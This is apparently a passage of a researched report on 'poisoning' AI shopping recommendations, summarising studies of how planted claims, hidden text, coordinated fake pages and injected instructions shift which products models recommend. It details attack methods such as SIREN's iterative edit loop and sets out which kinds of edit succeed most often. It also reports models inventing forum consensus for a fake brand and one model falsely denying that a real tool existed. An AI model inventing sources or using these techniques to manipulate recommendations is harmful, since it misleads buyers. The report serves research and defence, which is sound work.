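In FORGE, models sometimes caught the fake when they reasoned at length. Luo and Chen grouped the open-weights models' outputs by how they treated the fake and measured the length of the reasoning. The median was about 1,400 characters when the model recommended the fake, about 1,300 when the fake never came up, and nearly 8,000 when the model mentioned the fake and then rejected it. Perhaps brief reasoning leads the model to accept the false pages, and only a long examination reverses that. The lengths can't prove this, because a model might also write more once it already has doubts.

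### Invented community discussion

The models also added supporting claims of their own. One question in FORGE asked for screen protectors, and the top three pages had been altered to praise an invented brand called Langyu. Claude Opus 4.7 put Langyu second and described it as "frequently recommended in V2EX-style technical communities" (V2EX is a Chinese technology forum). DeepSeek V4 Pro put it first and wrote that review sites and user forums often named it as the top choice. The altered pages contained neither statement. o4-mini left Langyu out when given the same pages.

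Luo and Chen then counted how often 14 phrases of this kind appeared across many answers. Depending on the model, the phrases were between 1.5 and 11 times as common in fooled answers as in the others, while cautious wording was rarer. The count can't show that the models invented every such claim, but the screen protector case, where the communities cited had never heard of Langyu, shows that models do invent some. An invented consensus is worse for a buyer than a plain repetition of the false page, because someone who distrusts a single review may be reassured to hear that whole communities agree.

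### How models weigh one source against another

Models do favour some kinds of source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weights models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, product or place, and asked which value was right. They first recorded the probability the model gave to table A with no sources named. Then they attributed each table to a source and recorded the probability again. The change is the model's source preference:

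preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

If a model's support for table A rises from 50% to 70% when A comes from a government registry and B from a social media account, the preference is 0.20. Most of the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. All 13 also favored sources with more readers or followers.

That order is sensible, but it could reverse when the researchers repeated the claim from a less credible source. The government offices and newspapers were also invented, so an official-sounding name was enough to earn trust. Asking a model which source it trusts does not reliably show which one it will favour. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one kind of source as more credible but had favoured the other when it answered.

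Chen and colleagues studied repetition on the web, again with Gemini 3 Flash. Copies of the same source had little effect, but pages that seemed to come from different kinds of source, such as an institution, a news site and a forum, had a large one. The model endorsed the planted product in 39% of cases with one such page, 55% with two and 77% with three, even though the attacker had written all of them. Firm X would therefore gain more from three different-looking websites than from posting the same article three times.

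A model may also fail to use a skill that it has. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, wrote workplace message threads in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some threads, one source gave impossibly precise statistics. An analyst might report that a company kept 49% of its customers, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. A survey of 2,400 customers can't be that precise. The usual formula gives a margin of

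1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2,400) ≈ 0.02

or two percentage points either way, so the true interval would be about 47% to 51%.

When the researchers showed models the customer figures alone and asked for a statistical review, all six models identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. (An impossible figure in a marketing example was much harder, and most models nearly always missed it.) In the full thread, the same flaw did little to reduce the analyst's influence. Pradhan and Goley measured that influence as

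(ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a the analyst's figure and c the average of the others. A score of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it followed the analyst. In one case the others said about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked in its reasoning that the interval was suspicious, then estimated 52–55% anyway. Taking the middle of that range, the score is (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.86.

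Across all models and subjects, impossible statistics added roughly 74% as much influence as valid ones. Telling models to check the numbers reduced their reliance on some false statistics, but also on valid ones. The tests used office messages, not product pages, so the result doesn't give a rate for shopping advice. But it suggests why a fake review with a precise-looking test result might influence a model that could have spotted the error if asked about it directly.

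Small models seem to have very little resistance to false text. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave three of them a misleading passage and examined the 2,350 questions they answered rather than declined. They repeated the planted falsehood in 59.6% of cases, gave some other wrong answer in 36.2%, and kept to the correct answer in 4.3%. These results probably matter to firms that run small models on their own computers to save money.

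### When the tool can keep searching

One objection to FORGE is that the models could not search beyond the pages they were given. They received ten pages, the top three of which praised Langyu, and an instruction to give a recommendation directly. A model that recommended Langyu was, in a sense, reporting its evidence accurately. A tool with live search could look for Langyu's website or a second opinion and find nothing.

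In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) let the models search four small imitation internets with 15,476 generated articles about invented events and organisations, so that no model could answer from memory. Several articles supported each true answer. When one false article was added at the top of the first set of results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though the models could keep searching and reading for up to 100 rounds. The models seldom searched much further when sources conflicted, and they remained highly confident in their wrong answers. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. The invented worlds also removed the prior knowledge that seems to protect models in familiar markets, so this is close to a worst case.

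The tests by Chen and colleagues, which also allowed further searches, produced much lower success rates. Across 13 models and several kinds of attack, including hidden text, which rarely worked, the rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet detected signs of coordination in the planted pages and based its answers on the other pages.

This reverses the order of those two models in FORGE's main test, where Gemini 3 Flash did best and Sonnet recommended the fake about half the time. FORGE's smaller tests resolve much of this conflict. Chen and colleagues used English questions and pages written from scratch by a language model. Sonnet was the most resistant of the 12 models to invented reviews in FORGE, and it did better than Gemini 3 Flash in FORGE's English test. Sonnet may be good at detecting artificial pages but poor at detecting a false name in a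 genuine one. A single success rate for a model is therefore of little use without a description of the false pages.

Suspicion can also lead a model to reject accurate information. In a side test, Chen and colleagues asked Sonnet to recommend add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw, using search results with nothing planted in them. Sonnet gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or the add-on system existed. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly, but when the researchers planted three pages about an invented add-on, it recommended that add-on every time.

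### Would a person do better?

If a careful shopper would also have chosen Langyu from the same ten pages, the fault lies more with the pages and the search engine than with the model's judgement. Luo and Chen did not give their pages to people, so FORGE can't show whether a careful shopper would have made the same choice.

Other studies give mixed evidence. Shah and Ozgur report that people could answer the study's questions by comparing sources, which suggests that the models missed something a reader can find. But *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) concludes that neither people nor machines can tell fake product reviews written by a language model from real ones. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) showed people and three models the same comments on news stories, sometimes labelled as written by a human or an AI. It found that the labelling biased people's judgement of the comments'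 logic more than it biased the models'.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison of people and models in *The Facade of Truth*. They had a language model write evidence for false news claims and revise it until nothing in it clashed with well-known facts. Human experts judged 89.5% of this evidence credible. Seven models rated how far they believed the claims, from 1 to 5. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 with no evidence to 3.91 with the revised evidence. With cruder fake evidence from an earlier method, the average was 1.72, so GPT-5 did not believe claims just because they came with evidence. The experts rated the evidence and the models rated the claims, so the figures don't show who was easier to fool, but they suggest that a sceptical human reader would often have struggled too.

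People's habit of asking who benefits from a claim may help them here. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found a scientific study less credible after learning that a private company had paid for it. A buyer who opens a forum thread might notice that the account praising Firm X is a week old and has no posts about anything else. A buyer who reads only the AI tool's answer doesn't see those details, and may instead read that the firm has a good reputation among small businesses.

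## The view that it is search marketing, now aimed at AI tools

Marketers and search specialists would find Firm X familiar. Businesses have long written their web pages partly for the software that ranks them. This is called search engine optimisation (SEO), and much of it is routine and useful. For example, a bookkeeper who lists her prices as text instead of in an image helps both the search engine and her customers. On this view, GEO is the same work aimed at AI tools, and planted text is a newer kind of search spam.

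The tricks are old too. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, points out that white text on a white background was an SEO trick 25 years ago. Other site owners stuffed their pages with search terms. Bing banned that, with a penalty of demotion or removal from the results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Updates Webmaster Guidelines*. Some people bought expired web addresses to profit from the previous owner's reputation. Google (2024) gives the example of a former medical site that a buyer fills with low-quality pages. Search companies responded to each trick with a rule and a penalty. People still use search engines after decades of these tricks, so marketers can argue that policing works well enough without being perfect.

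They can also argue that AI tools have to get their information about suppliers from somewhere. If honest firms refuse to write with these tools in mind, more of that information will come from firms like X. Microsoft openly encourages honest writing of this kind. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft's February 2026 rewrite of the Bing rules for website owners mentions GEO by name and advises owners to state facts directly, keep each page to one subject and put the essentials near the top. A supplier who follows that advice probably makes the buyer's shortlist more accurate.

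### How marketers measure success

Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term GEO in a 2023 paper. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) credits that paper with introducing "organic" optimisation for AI answers, in which a firm edits its content instead of paying the search company for a place.

Success is harder to measure than in ordinary search. A results page gives each site a numbered position, but an AI answer may name a firm first, mention it in passing, cite its page without naming it, or leave it out. Marketers therefore speak of a firm's visibility. Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* explains how a Chinese trade standard of September 2026 defines the basic measure:

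visibility rate = answers that mention or recommend the brand / all answers collected

If a firm appears in 12 of 30 answers, its rate is 40%. The questions must be about a category, such as which invoicing tool suits a small firm. If a question names the brand, the answer will almost always name it too, which would inflate the rate.

An AI tool can give different answers to the same question, so a handful of runs shows very little. With a true rate p and n independent runs, the standard deviation of the measured rate is

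√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a firm that appears in half of all answers, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five runs and 9 points with thirty. About 19% of the time, the firm will appear in only one of five runs or in none. A marketer could mistake that for a collapse, or could present the return to normal as the result of good work. The standard requires at least 30 runs per reported figure.

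### When every firm does it

Caville and colleagues cite C-SEO Bench, a test which found that one publisher's gains in visibility may not last when several publishers optimise at once. If every supplier uses the same method, it can't move them all up a shortlist of three. If the suppliers compete by writing clearer pages, the ranking may end up unchanged, but the buyer gets clearer information.

According to Caville and colleagues, Nestaas and colleagues used the term "preference manipulation" for the hostile counterpart of GEO, in which an attacker writes a page or product description so that the model promotes the attacker's product over its rivals. Caville and colleagues tried this on two Claude models by repeatedly editing one of the pages the model would read, aiming to get a real business into first place. They succeeded in 62 of 124 trials, each with up to 20 attempts. They gave the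 pages to the models directly, so the result doesn't account for the difficulty of getting a page into the search results.

If one firm can gain this way, its rivals have a reason to try it too. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. As an invented example, suppose 100 buyers a month ask an AI tool for an invoicing supplier.

- If Firm X and supplier B are both honest, each wins 40 customers and 20 buyers go elsewhere.
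- If only one of them poisons, it wins 60 customers. Its fake reviews cost as much as it earns from 5 customers, which leaves 55. The honest firm wins 15.
- If both poison, their campaigns cancel out, the shortlists get worse and more buyers go elsewhere. Each firm wins 30 customers, or 25 after the cost of the reviews.

| | Supplier B stays honest | Supplier B poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Firm X stays honest | X: 40, B: 40 | X: 15, B: 55 |
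| Firm X poisons | X: 55, B: 15 | X: 25, B: 25 |

Firm X does better by poisoning, whether or not supplier B does the same. It gets 55 instead of 40 if B is honest, and 25 instead of 15 if B poisons. Supplier B faces the same choice, so both poison and each gets 25, although both would have gotten 40 by staying honest. Buyers also lose, though the table doesn't include them.

A penalty can remove this temptation. Firm X gains 15 customers by poisoning against an honest rival, so the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss) must exceed the profit from 15 customers. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the loss must exceed the profit from 300 customers. The marketers' case therefore depends on whether search companies and regulators catch enough firms and punish them heavily enough.

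### The invented wristband

On 15 March 2026, the annual consumer rights programme on China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, showed how the trade works. An industry insider made up a smart wristband called the Apollo-9. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) lists features including "quantum-entanglement sensors" and a "black hole-level battery life".

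The insider used a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System, sold openly on a Chinese shopping site. It produced more than a dozen promotional articles, and he then added 11 more, including expert reviews, industry rankings and user reviews. According to China Media Project (2026), a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband within hours, and three days later several platforms were recommending it.

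This was a television demonstration with one product and unnamed chatbots, so it gives no success rate. It does include a step that Luo and Chen left out of FORGE, because the insider had to get his pages into live search results and succeeded. He also chose a gadget, and electronics were among the harder products to fake in FORGE.

Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒*, a text of the broadcast, includes sales talk from GEO providers. One manager, Wang, claimed to have served more than 200 clients in a year and to be able to put a client in the top three on any platform. He added that AI tools change their algorithms every week, so his firm has to keep feeding them promotional articles. That may be true, but it also gives the firm a reason to keep charging clients. Another manager, Zhang, described building a complete chain of evidence, so that a model that cross-checks several sources concludes that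 the client is better than its competitors. Experiments with agreeing pages by Chen and colleagues suggest that he understood this weakness well.

The business seems to be growing fast. The research firm Analysys estimated China's GEO market at about 250 million yuan in 2025 and forecast 3 billion for 2026, according to MGR Online's *แฉขบวนการ ‘วางยา AI’ ในจีน! ใช้รีวิวปลอมปั่นแบรนด์กำมะลอติดอันดับแชตบอต*. These figures cover the whole trade and don't separate out the dishonest part.

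### What regulators and the trade did next

China's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, responded within a day. It activated an emergency procedure and sent out enforcement staff, according to *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches* (Zhang, 2026), though the response covered everything in the programme, including food safety. Several GEO companies published statements distancing themselves from the cheats, and more than ten signed a pact to improve content instead of manipulating results.

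Chinese officials still treat the business much as the marketers do, as a legitimate trade in which some people cheat. In June the regulator and five other agencies issued a policy paper that encourages the use of AI in advertising and also calls for action against illegal AI-generated adverts. The policy paper is not binding, according to Mondaq's *New Chinese Policy Encourages AI In Advertising*.

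In September the China Association of Commercial Advertising issued the five-part standard that defines the visibility rate. It grades GEO providers from A to D, lists banned tactics and forbids providers from promising "absolute control of model output". Wang's guarantee of a top-three place seems to be the kind of promise the drafters meant to ban. The standard is voluntary, so its force depends on clients writing it into contracts and regulators referring to it. Search Engine Journal suspects that the industry partly wanted to define good behaviour before a regulator did so more strictly.

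In October, Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small GEO provider 50,000 yuan, the first penalty in these accounts. Sina's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports that the provider had worked out what AI tools tend to include and then invented rankings in bulk. The fine looks too small to change the payoffs in the table. A provider with 200 clients, the number Wang claims, could recover it by charging each one 250 yuan more.

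Much less is known about what the AI companies have done. Search Engine Journal's timeline from March to September lists steps by the broadcaster, the regulator, GEO firms and the advertising trade, but none by a chatbot's maker. The search company 360 and the question-and-answer site Zhihu did help draft the standard. Because the broadcast did not name the chatbots it fooled, outsiders can't easily check whether the chatbots' makers have fixed anything.

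### What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI forbid

Google used to define spam as content designed to deceive users or to manipulate its search systems into ranking it highly. On 15 May 2026 it extended the definition to include attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) points out that Google added no new rules, so firms have to work out how the old ones apply.

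Several of Google's rules fit Firm X closely. Google bans text that a site hides from visitors solely to manipulate search engines, and gives white text on a white background as an example. It bans cloaking, which means showing search engines different content from what people see. It also bans publishing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, and it counts deliberately false information about a business as fraud. A site that breaks these rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

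A fake review on a forum is harder to punish. Google's rules cover spam that users post on other people's sites, but Google can lower the forum page's ranking without penalizing Firm X's own website. Firm X would then lose the benefit of one post and could write another.

Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* quotes a short rule at the end of Microsoft's Bing guidelines that banned planted instructions. When Microsoft rewrote the guidelines in February 2026, it expanded this rule into a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026), the penalties include lower visibility in Bing, less chance that Copilot will use the site, and removal from the index.

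The new Bing guidelines also forbid "artificially engineered language", which covers text designed to trigger citations in AI answers. But they also advise site owners on how to get their pages selected for those answers. Seeking a citation therefore can't be a violation in itself, and honest marketers have to guess how much engineering Microsoft will tolerate.

OpenAI has described the factors ChatGPT uses to rank pages, but that description is not a rule that publishers can be penalized for breaking. A penalty from one company also may not protect another company's users. If Google removes a page from its results, an AI tool that searches a different index may still find it.

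### Where optimisation becomes poisoning

Company rules differ and leave room for judgement, so a firm that buys GEO services needs tests it can apply itself. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, Chen and Zhu (2026), two competition-law scholars at Nankai University, propose four questions: Is the content true? Did the firm spread it by proper means? Can readers recognise it as promotion? Does it mislead consumers or harm fair competition? The last question is hard to answer before the damage is done. The other three, together with Google's rules on hidden text, suggest three tests that a firm can run on a page before publishing it.

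A claim passes the test of truth if a stranger could confirm it, for instance by asking the body that supposedly gave Firm X its award. Disclosure means the reader can see who wrote the text and who paid for it. The firm can compare what people and machines receive by running the page through a text extractor and checking the result against the page in a browser. Some differences are harmless, such as text that opens when a visitor clicks on it and text meant for the screen readers that blind people use, both of which Google allows.

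| Practice | True | Author and payment disclosed | Same text for people and machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own price page, rewritten so that each plan's cost is clear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accurate paid review, marked as paid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employee's accurate forum post, written as if by a customer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Firm X's review with the invented award | No | No | Yes |
| Firm X's white-letter note to AI tools | Makes no claim | No | No |
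| One accurate, flattering fact repeated on many sites that the firm secretly owns | Yes | No | Yes |

A firm that fails any of these tests gets its recommendation by deceiving somebody, and it seems reasonable to call that poisoning. Some "Summarize with AI" links also include a request that the assistant remember the firm. These fail the third test because the button's label doesn't mention the request.

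Marketers and their critics are most likely to disagree about the last row. Chen and Zhu say that publishing true information many times is not in itself unlawful. But they warn that a firm can mislead without any plain falsehood, by repeating only its strengths until the AI tool reaches a one-sided conclusion. Whether the repetition misleads depends mostly on disclosure. If all the sites named their owner, a buyer or a well-designed tool could count them as one source.

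### One answer instead of a list of links

Critics of the marketing view say that the comparison with search fails because an AI tool merges several pages into one recommendation, while a results page or a review site shows separate entries that the reader can weigh. Caville and colleagues argue that merging can hide where each claim came from and how much it influenced the recommendation. A sentence from Firm X's own page may then look like the tool's independent judgement.

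Marketers can reply that AI answers link to their sources. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* (2025) says that Bing's AI summaries do. Marketers can add that search rankings have always steered people who never asked how the rankings worked. Caville and colleagues cite field evidence from the travel site Expedia that an option's position affects whether customers look at it.

Links help, but they don't show how much each page contributed to the ranking, or that one firm wrote three of the pages. They also can't show that a source is made up, as when models in FORGE invented a community discussion to support a fake brand.

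Manipulation is also harder to police in AI answers. In ordinary search, supplier B can look up its category, see a suspicious page above its own and report it to Google. But only the buyer sees the AI answer they receive, and supplier B may get a different one when it asks the same question. Supplier B would have to ask dozens of times to find out whether Firm X has displaced it. For the AI answers in Google's results, it would have to do this by hand or get Google's permission, because Google treats automated queries to check rankings as spam.

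Search companies could also easily separate adverts from other results, because advertisers paid them directly. Bing labels its paid adverts and doesn't let websites buy a better position among the ordinary results. Firm X pays a GEO provider instead, so the AI tool's maker receives no payment and has nothing to label. According to The Star, the Chinese shoppers who asked for a wristband were getting adverts without knowing it.

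## Whether instructions or false claims change a recommendation more

Suppose Firm X can edit one page that a buyer's AI tool will read. The firm could add an instruction to rank Firm X first, or a false claim that Firm X tops the rankings. If the instruction usually works better, developers could fix most of the problem by stopping models from following instructions in web pages.

Three studies from 2026 tested both instructions and false claims on the same models. False claims usually changed recommendations more, especially on recent Claude models. The clearest exception is GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model that responded more strongly to an instruction.

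### How SIREN finds a winning edit

Caville and colleagues made the most detailed comparison with SIREN, their method of repeatedly editing one page to get a chosen business into first place. It runs three language models in a loop:

1. The attacker proposes edits to the page.
2. The target, which is the model under test, reads the edited page along with the other search results and writes a ranked list.
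3. The judge finds the business's place in that list and gives the answer a quality score.
4. The attacker sees all of this and tries again, starting from a clean copy of the page. The loop ends when the business reaches first place or after 20 attempts.

Claude Sonnet 5 was always the attacker and the judge, and the targets were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. For the published results, the researchers extracted the rankings again with a fixed program and checked them by hand.

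The researchers saved real web pages once for each question and target, then gave the target the same pages in the same order every time. They never changed a live page. They tested only Claude because Anthropic's service was the only one they examined that let them both save the text of fetched pages and return it as search results.

The four questions asked for restaurants in a large city, wildlife tours in a regional city, hotels in a European capital and vegan pizza in a European capital. Testing each question on two target models gave eight query-model contexts. The chosen business was missing from the original answer in seven contexts and came last of three in the eighth. The edited page was an independent blog or guide in six contexts and the business's own website in two.

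SIREN has 23 kinds of edit, and each trial uses only one. Some edits put text where visitors can see it. Others put it in link and image descriptions, or in metadata, the lines that describe a page to software. Some also encode the text so people can't easily read it.

The text is either a claim or an instruction. Claims include invented answers to common questions, statements that experts prefer the business, and made-up rankings with the business at the top (seeded lists). Instructions imitate messages from the system's developer and tell the model to rank the business first or leave out a rival.

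### Normalised rank gain

First place is a strict test, so Caville and colleagues also measured how far the business moved. They adapted a measure called normalised rank gain (NRG) from Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*:

NRG = (ρ₀ − ρ*) / (L − 1)

Here ρ₀ is the business's original place, ρ* is the best place it reached in up to 20 attempts, and L is the length of the list the user asked for. A business missing from the list counts as place L + 1. Results above 1 become 1, and those below −1 become −1.

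Suppose the buyer asks for five suppliers and Firm X is not among them, so it starts in sixth place. If its best edit takes it to third, its NRG is (6 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. Reaching second gives (6 − 2) / 4 = 1. Reaching first gives 1.25, which is capped at 1, so a business that was not on the original list gets the same score for reaching first or second.

### What won first place

To check whether the 62 first places in 124 trials were due to chance, the researchers ran the unedited pages 20 times in each context. The business never came first in those 160 runs.

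The researchers tried all 23 kinds of edit in four contexts, a total of 92 trials that they call the full sweeps. They then tried eight of the most successful kinds in the other four contexts. The first-place rate was 43.5% in the full sweeps and 68.8% in the later trials. The later rate is higher partly because the researchers had dropped the weaker edits. The table covers the full sweeps.

| Type of edit | Reached first place | Mean NRG |
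|---|---|---|
| Visible claims and seeded lists | 10 of 12 (83.3%) | 0.958 |
| Claims and lists in metadata | 9 of 16 (56.3%) | 0.797 |
| Encoded claims and lists in metadata | 8 of 16 (50.0%) | 0.594 |
| Encoded claims and instructions elsewhere on the page | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 0.500 |
| Claims and instructions in link and image descriptions | 5 of 20 (25.0%) | 0.312 |
| Visible instructions | 2 of 12 (16.7%) | 0.208 |

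Visible claims and visible instructions went into the same part of the page in the same way, so they make a fairly clean comparison. Caville and colleagues also compared the two forms in link and image descriptions, with and without encoding. These are the mean gains for each model:

| Where the text went | Haiku: claims | Haiku: instructions | Sonnet: claims | Sonnet: instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
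| Visible text | 1.000 | 0.375 | 0.917 | 0.042 |
| Link and image descriptions | 0.500 | 0.292 | 0.625 | 0.000 |
| Link and image descriptions, encoded | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Instructions had some effect on Haiku and almost none on Sonnet. Sonnet sometimes recognised an instruction and named the page it came from. Neither model consistently identified the false claims as manipulation.

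The gap between 83.3% and 16.7% probably overstates the difference. One of the three kinds of visible instruction was an order not to recommend a rival, which does little for a business that isn't on the list, and it never won first place. Leaving it out raises the rate for visible instructions to 2 of 8, or 25%, and both of those wins came from the same context, restaurants with Haiku. In visible text, a plain order to rank the business first won in one context out of four, while a plain claim that it is the best choice won in three. The result was the same in link and image descriptions. Claims still do better, but four contexts are weak evidence for the exact size of the gap.

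### Rehearsing the edit

The first attempt at an edit put the business in first place in only 9.7% of all trials. The business reached first place within five attempts in 32.3% of trials and within twenty in 50%. No first attempt succeeded in the full sweeps on Sonnet.

The researchers describe one trial in which the attacker promoted a wildlife tour company through link and image descriptions on the company's own website. General praise earned only an honourable mention. Sonnet was citing review scores for the company's rivals, so the attacker invented similar figures, and the company rose to second. When the attacker repeated the claim across many more links, the company dropped off the list, perhaps because this looked like spam. The attacker removed the extra copies, and on the ninth attempt the company came first. Sonnet had written that the company "markets itself as" top-rated when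 it ranked second, but stated the invented figures as fact once it ranked first.

Caville and colleagues replayed each winning edit in ten new sessions to test whether it would keep working. The business came first in 80.5% of the replays (93.6% on Haiku and 58.3% on Sonnet). When an edit failed on Sonnet, the business usually disappeared from the list rather than dropping a place or two.

An edit developed on one model may also work on another. For the vegan pizza question, edits developed on Sonnet won first place in every replay on Haiku, while edits developed on Haiku won only 17.5% of the time on Sonnet. A firm that doesn't know which model its customers use might therefore do better to develop its edits on the more resistant model.

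These figures come from one provider and four questions. Trials in the same context share a question, a business and a set of pages, so they are not independent. The evidence is closer to eight cases than to 124. First-place rates in the full sweeps ranged from 26% to 78% depending on the context. Two of the four questions were about restaurants, the most vulnerable category in FORGE, so a market with famous brands might be harder to influence. The attacker could lie freely, and the researchers did not test whether truthful claims would work as well.

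### Why an added paragraph did badly in FORGE

In FORGE, adding a promotional paragraph to otherwise intact pages was the weakest of three methods, with an average fooled rate of 25%. SIREN also adds text to an intact page, but its visible claims nearly always changed the recommendation.

In FORGE, Luo and Chen promoted an invented brand that appeared nowhere else, while in SIREN, Caville and colleagues promoted a real business that the page already mentioned. FORGE's paragraph was 120 to 180 Chinese characters long, sat in the middle of each of three pages, and could not be revised. SIREN edited only one page, but the attacker could choose where to put the text and revise it up to 19 times. The attacker could also write a ranking that placed the business above named rivals, whereas FORGE's paragraph only praised the fake brand and left the surrounding reviews of real brands in place. SIREN's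 low success rate on first attempts suggests that revision explains much of the difference in results.

The FORGE average also combines very different results from individual models. GPT-5.4 never recommended the fake after reading an added paragraph, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 68% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 61%. For those two models, the paragraph was more effective than a swapped brand name, which led them to recommend the fake in 35% and 41% of cases on the same products. FORGE's pages contained no instructions, so the study can't show whether an instruction would have worked better.

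### The same hiding place with two kinds of text

Chen and colleagues made a small direct comparison in their tests of 13 models. They hid text in parts of a page's code that visitors don't see and made that page the top search result. The hidden text was an instruction to the AI tool to recommend a product in one version and invented evidence for the product in the other. The visible page and the hiding places were the same in both versions.

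The instruction succeeded in 2 of 572 trials (0.3%) and the invented evidence in 14 (2.4%). The difference is in the same direction as in SIREN, but eight of the 14 successes came from Gemini 3 Flash, and neither kind of hidden text ever worked on eight of the 13 models.

Visible false claims succeeded much more often than hidden instructions. A single official-looking page succeeded in 14.2% of trials, and three pages that seemed to agree independently succeeded in 24.8%. The most effective method, which succeeded in 37.2%, was a chain of an official-looking page, a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both. The researchers did not test visible instructions, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from using claims rather than instructions and how much came from the text being visible.

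### When an instruction backfires

An instruction can also hurt the brand it promotes. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for recommendations. Four of the documents covered a little-known pair from Edifier, and Paeng edited one of those four. One version added claims and persuasive writing, including an emotional story and a false first-place ranking. Another added only an instruction. A third added both and was about three times as long. The table shows how often the Edifier earbuds came first or second.

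| Model | No edit | Claims | Instruction | Both, in a longer document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The instruction helped Edifier on GPT-4o-mini but hurt it badly on Sonnet and Opus. Claims helped on all four models, although the increases for GPT-4o-mini and Opus were small enough to be due to chance.

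The edit's effect extended beyond the document it changed. When Paeng replaced that document with a review of another brand, Opus still recommended the Edifier earbuds in 28% of trials, based on the other three documents. With the combined edit, Opus never recommended them in 50 trials. The Claude models still answered but recommended other brands, so a buyer would see an ordinary shortlist without Edifier.

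SIREN would have missed this effect because it recorded only the best position the business reached. In seven of its eight contexts, the business also wasn't on the list initially, so it could not drop.

Paeng points out that somebody could use this to attack a competitor. Firm X might plant a clumsy instruction to recommend supplier B in a comment below a review of B, so that a suspicious model stops recommending B. Nobody in these studies tried this on a live tool. The main results also come from one product category and one form of instruction. When Paeng repeated the combined edit with Apple and Samsung earbuds, the drop on Opus was 34 points for Apple and 14 for Samsung, and the Samsung result could be chance.

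Paeng suggests that Anthropic's safety training causes the effect, but the experiment compared whole models, so it can't isolate the cause. Haiku, from the same family, showed no clear drop.

Developers have spent years training models to refuse planted instructions, which may partly explain the low success rates. If so, a model without that training might still follow them. GPT-4o-mini fits this explanation, but Paeng found that the instruction also increased recommendations on three GPT-5 models, including GPT-5.4, so a model's age alone doesn't explain the difference.

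### Practice can matter more than the kind of text

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer strong further evidence that claims can change a recommendation. Its method, CORE, adds text to the description of the last of ten products in an Amazon search. The text either reads like a customer's review or gives reasons for ranking the product highly, and a language model revises it after seeing each new ranking. Without added text, the product never reached the top five. The best version of the method put it first in 80.3% of cases across four models and 15 product categories.

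The researchers compared CORE with TAP, a method they class as prompt injection, and TAP did worse on every model. The comparison was uneven because they developed CORE's reviews and arguments on the same model they later tried to influence, but developed TAP's text on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and then moved it to the others. SIREN's replays showed that an edit can lose much of its effect when it is moved to a different model.

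Nimase and colleagues tested 15 methods on 729 products and documents, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. TAP had the largest gain when it could practise on the system it was attacking. The six best ordinary rewrites, which used techniques such as adding statistics or quotations, had average gains of 0.079 to 0.125. On a list of ten, a gain of 0.125 moves an item up about one place (0.125 × 9). Three methods that used the model's internal workings to find effective strings of text, but without access to the exact ranking prompt, gained only 0.013 to 0.031.

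Nimase and colleagues did not sort the winning texts into claims and instructions, so their results don't directly show which changes a recommendation more. The results suggest that a comparison is fair only when both kinds of text are refined through the same amount of trial and error, as they were in SIREN but not in CORE. The researchers also found that changing the evaluation script alone could change a method's measured gain fivefold. Their gains are therefore not comparable with SIREN's, which count the best of up to 20 attempts.

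### Getting the page read at all

*SAGEO Arena* (2026) criticises tests that, like SIREN, give the edited page directly to the model, because an edit can change whether a search system retrieves the page and ranks it highly enough to pass on. A paragraph of false praise might help the page rank by repeating words from the buyer's question, while an instruction to an AI model might add nothing relevant. None of the direct comparisons tested for this difference.

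The instructions on real websites are probably also cruder than those in the experiments. Khodayari and colleagues found that a few recurring templates accounted for most of them, while SIREN's attacker tailored each edit to one question and one model.

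## How common poisoned content is, and how often it works on live tools

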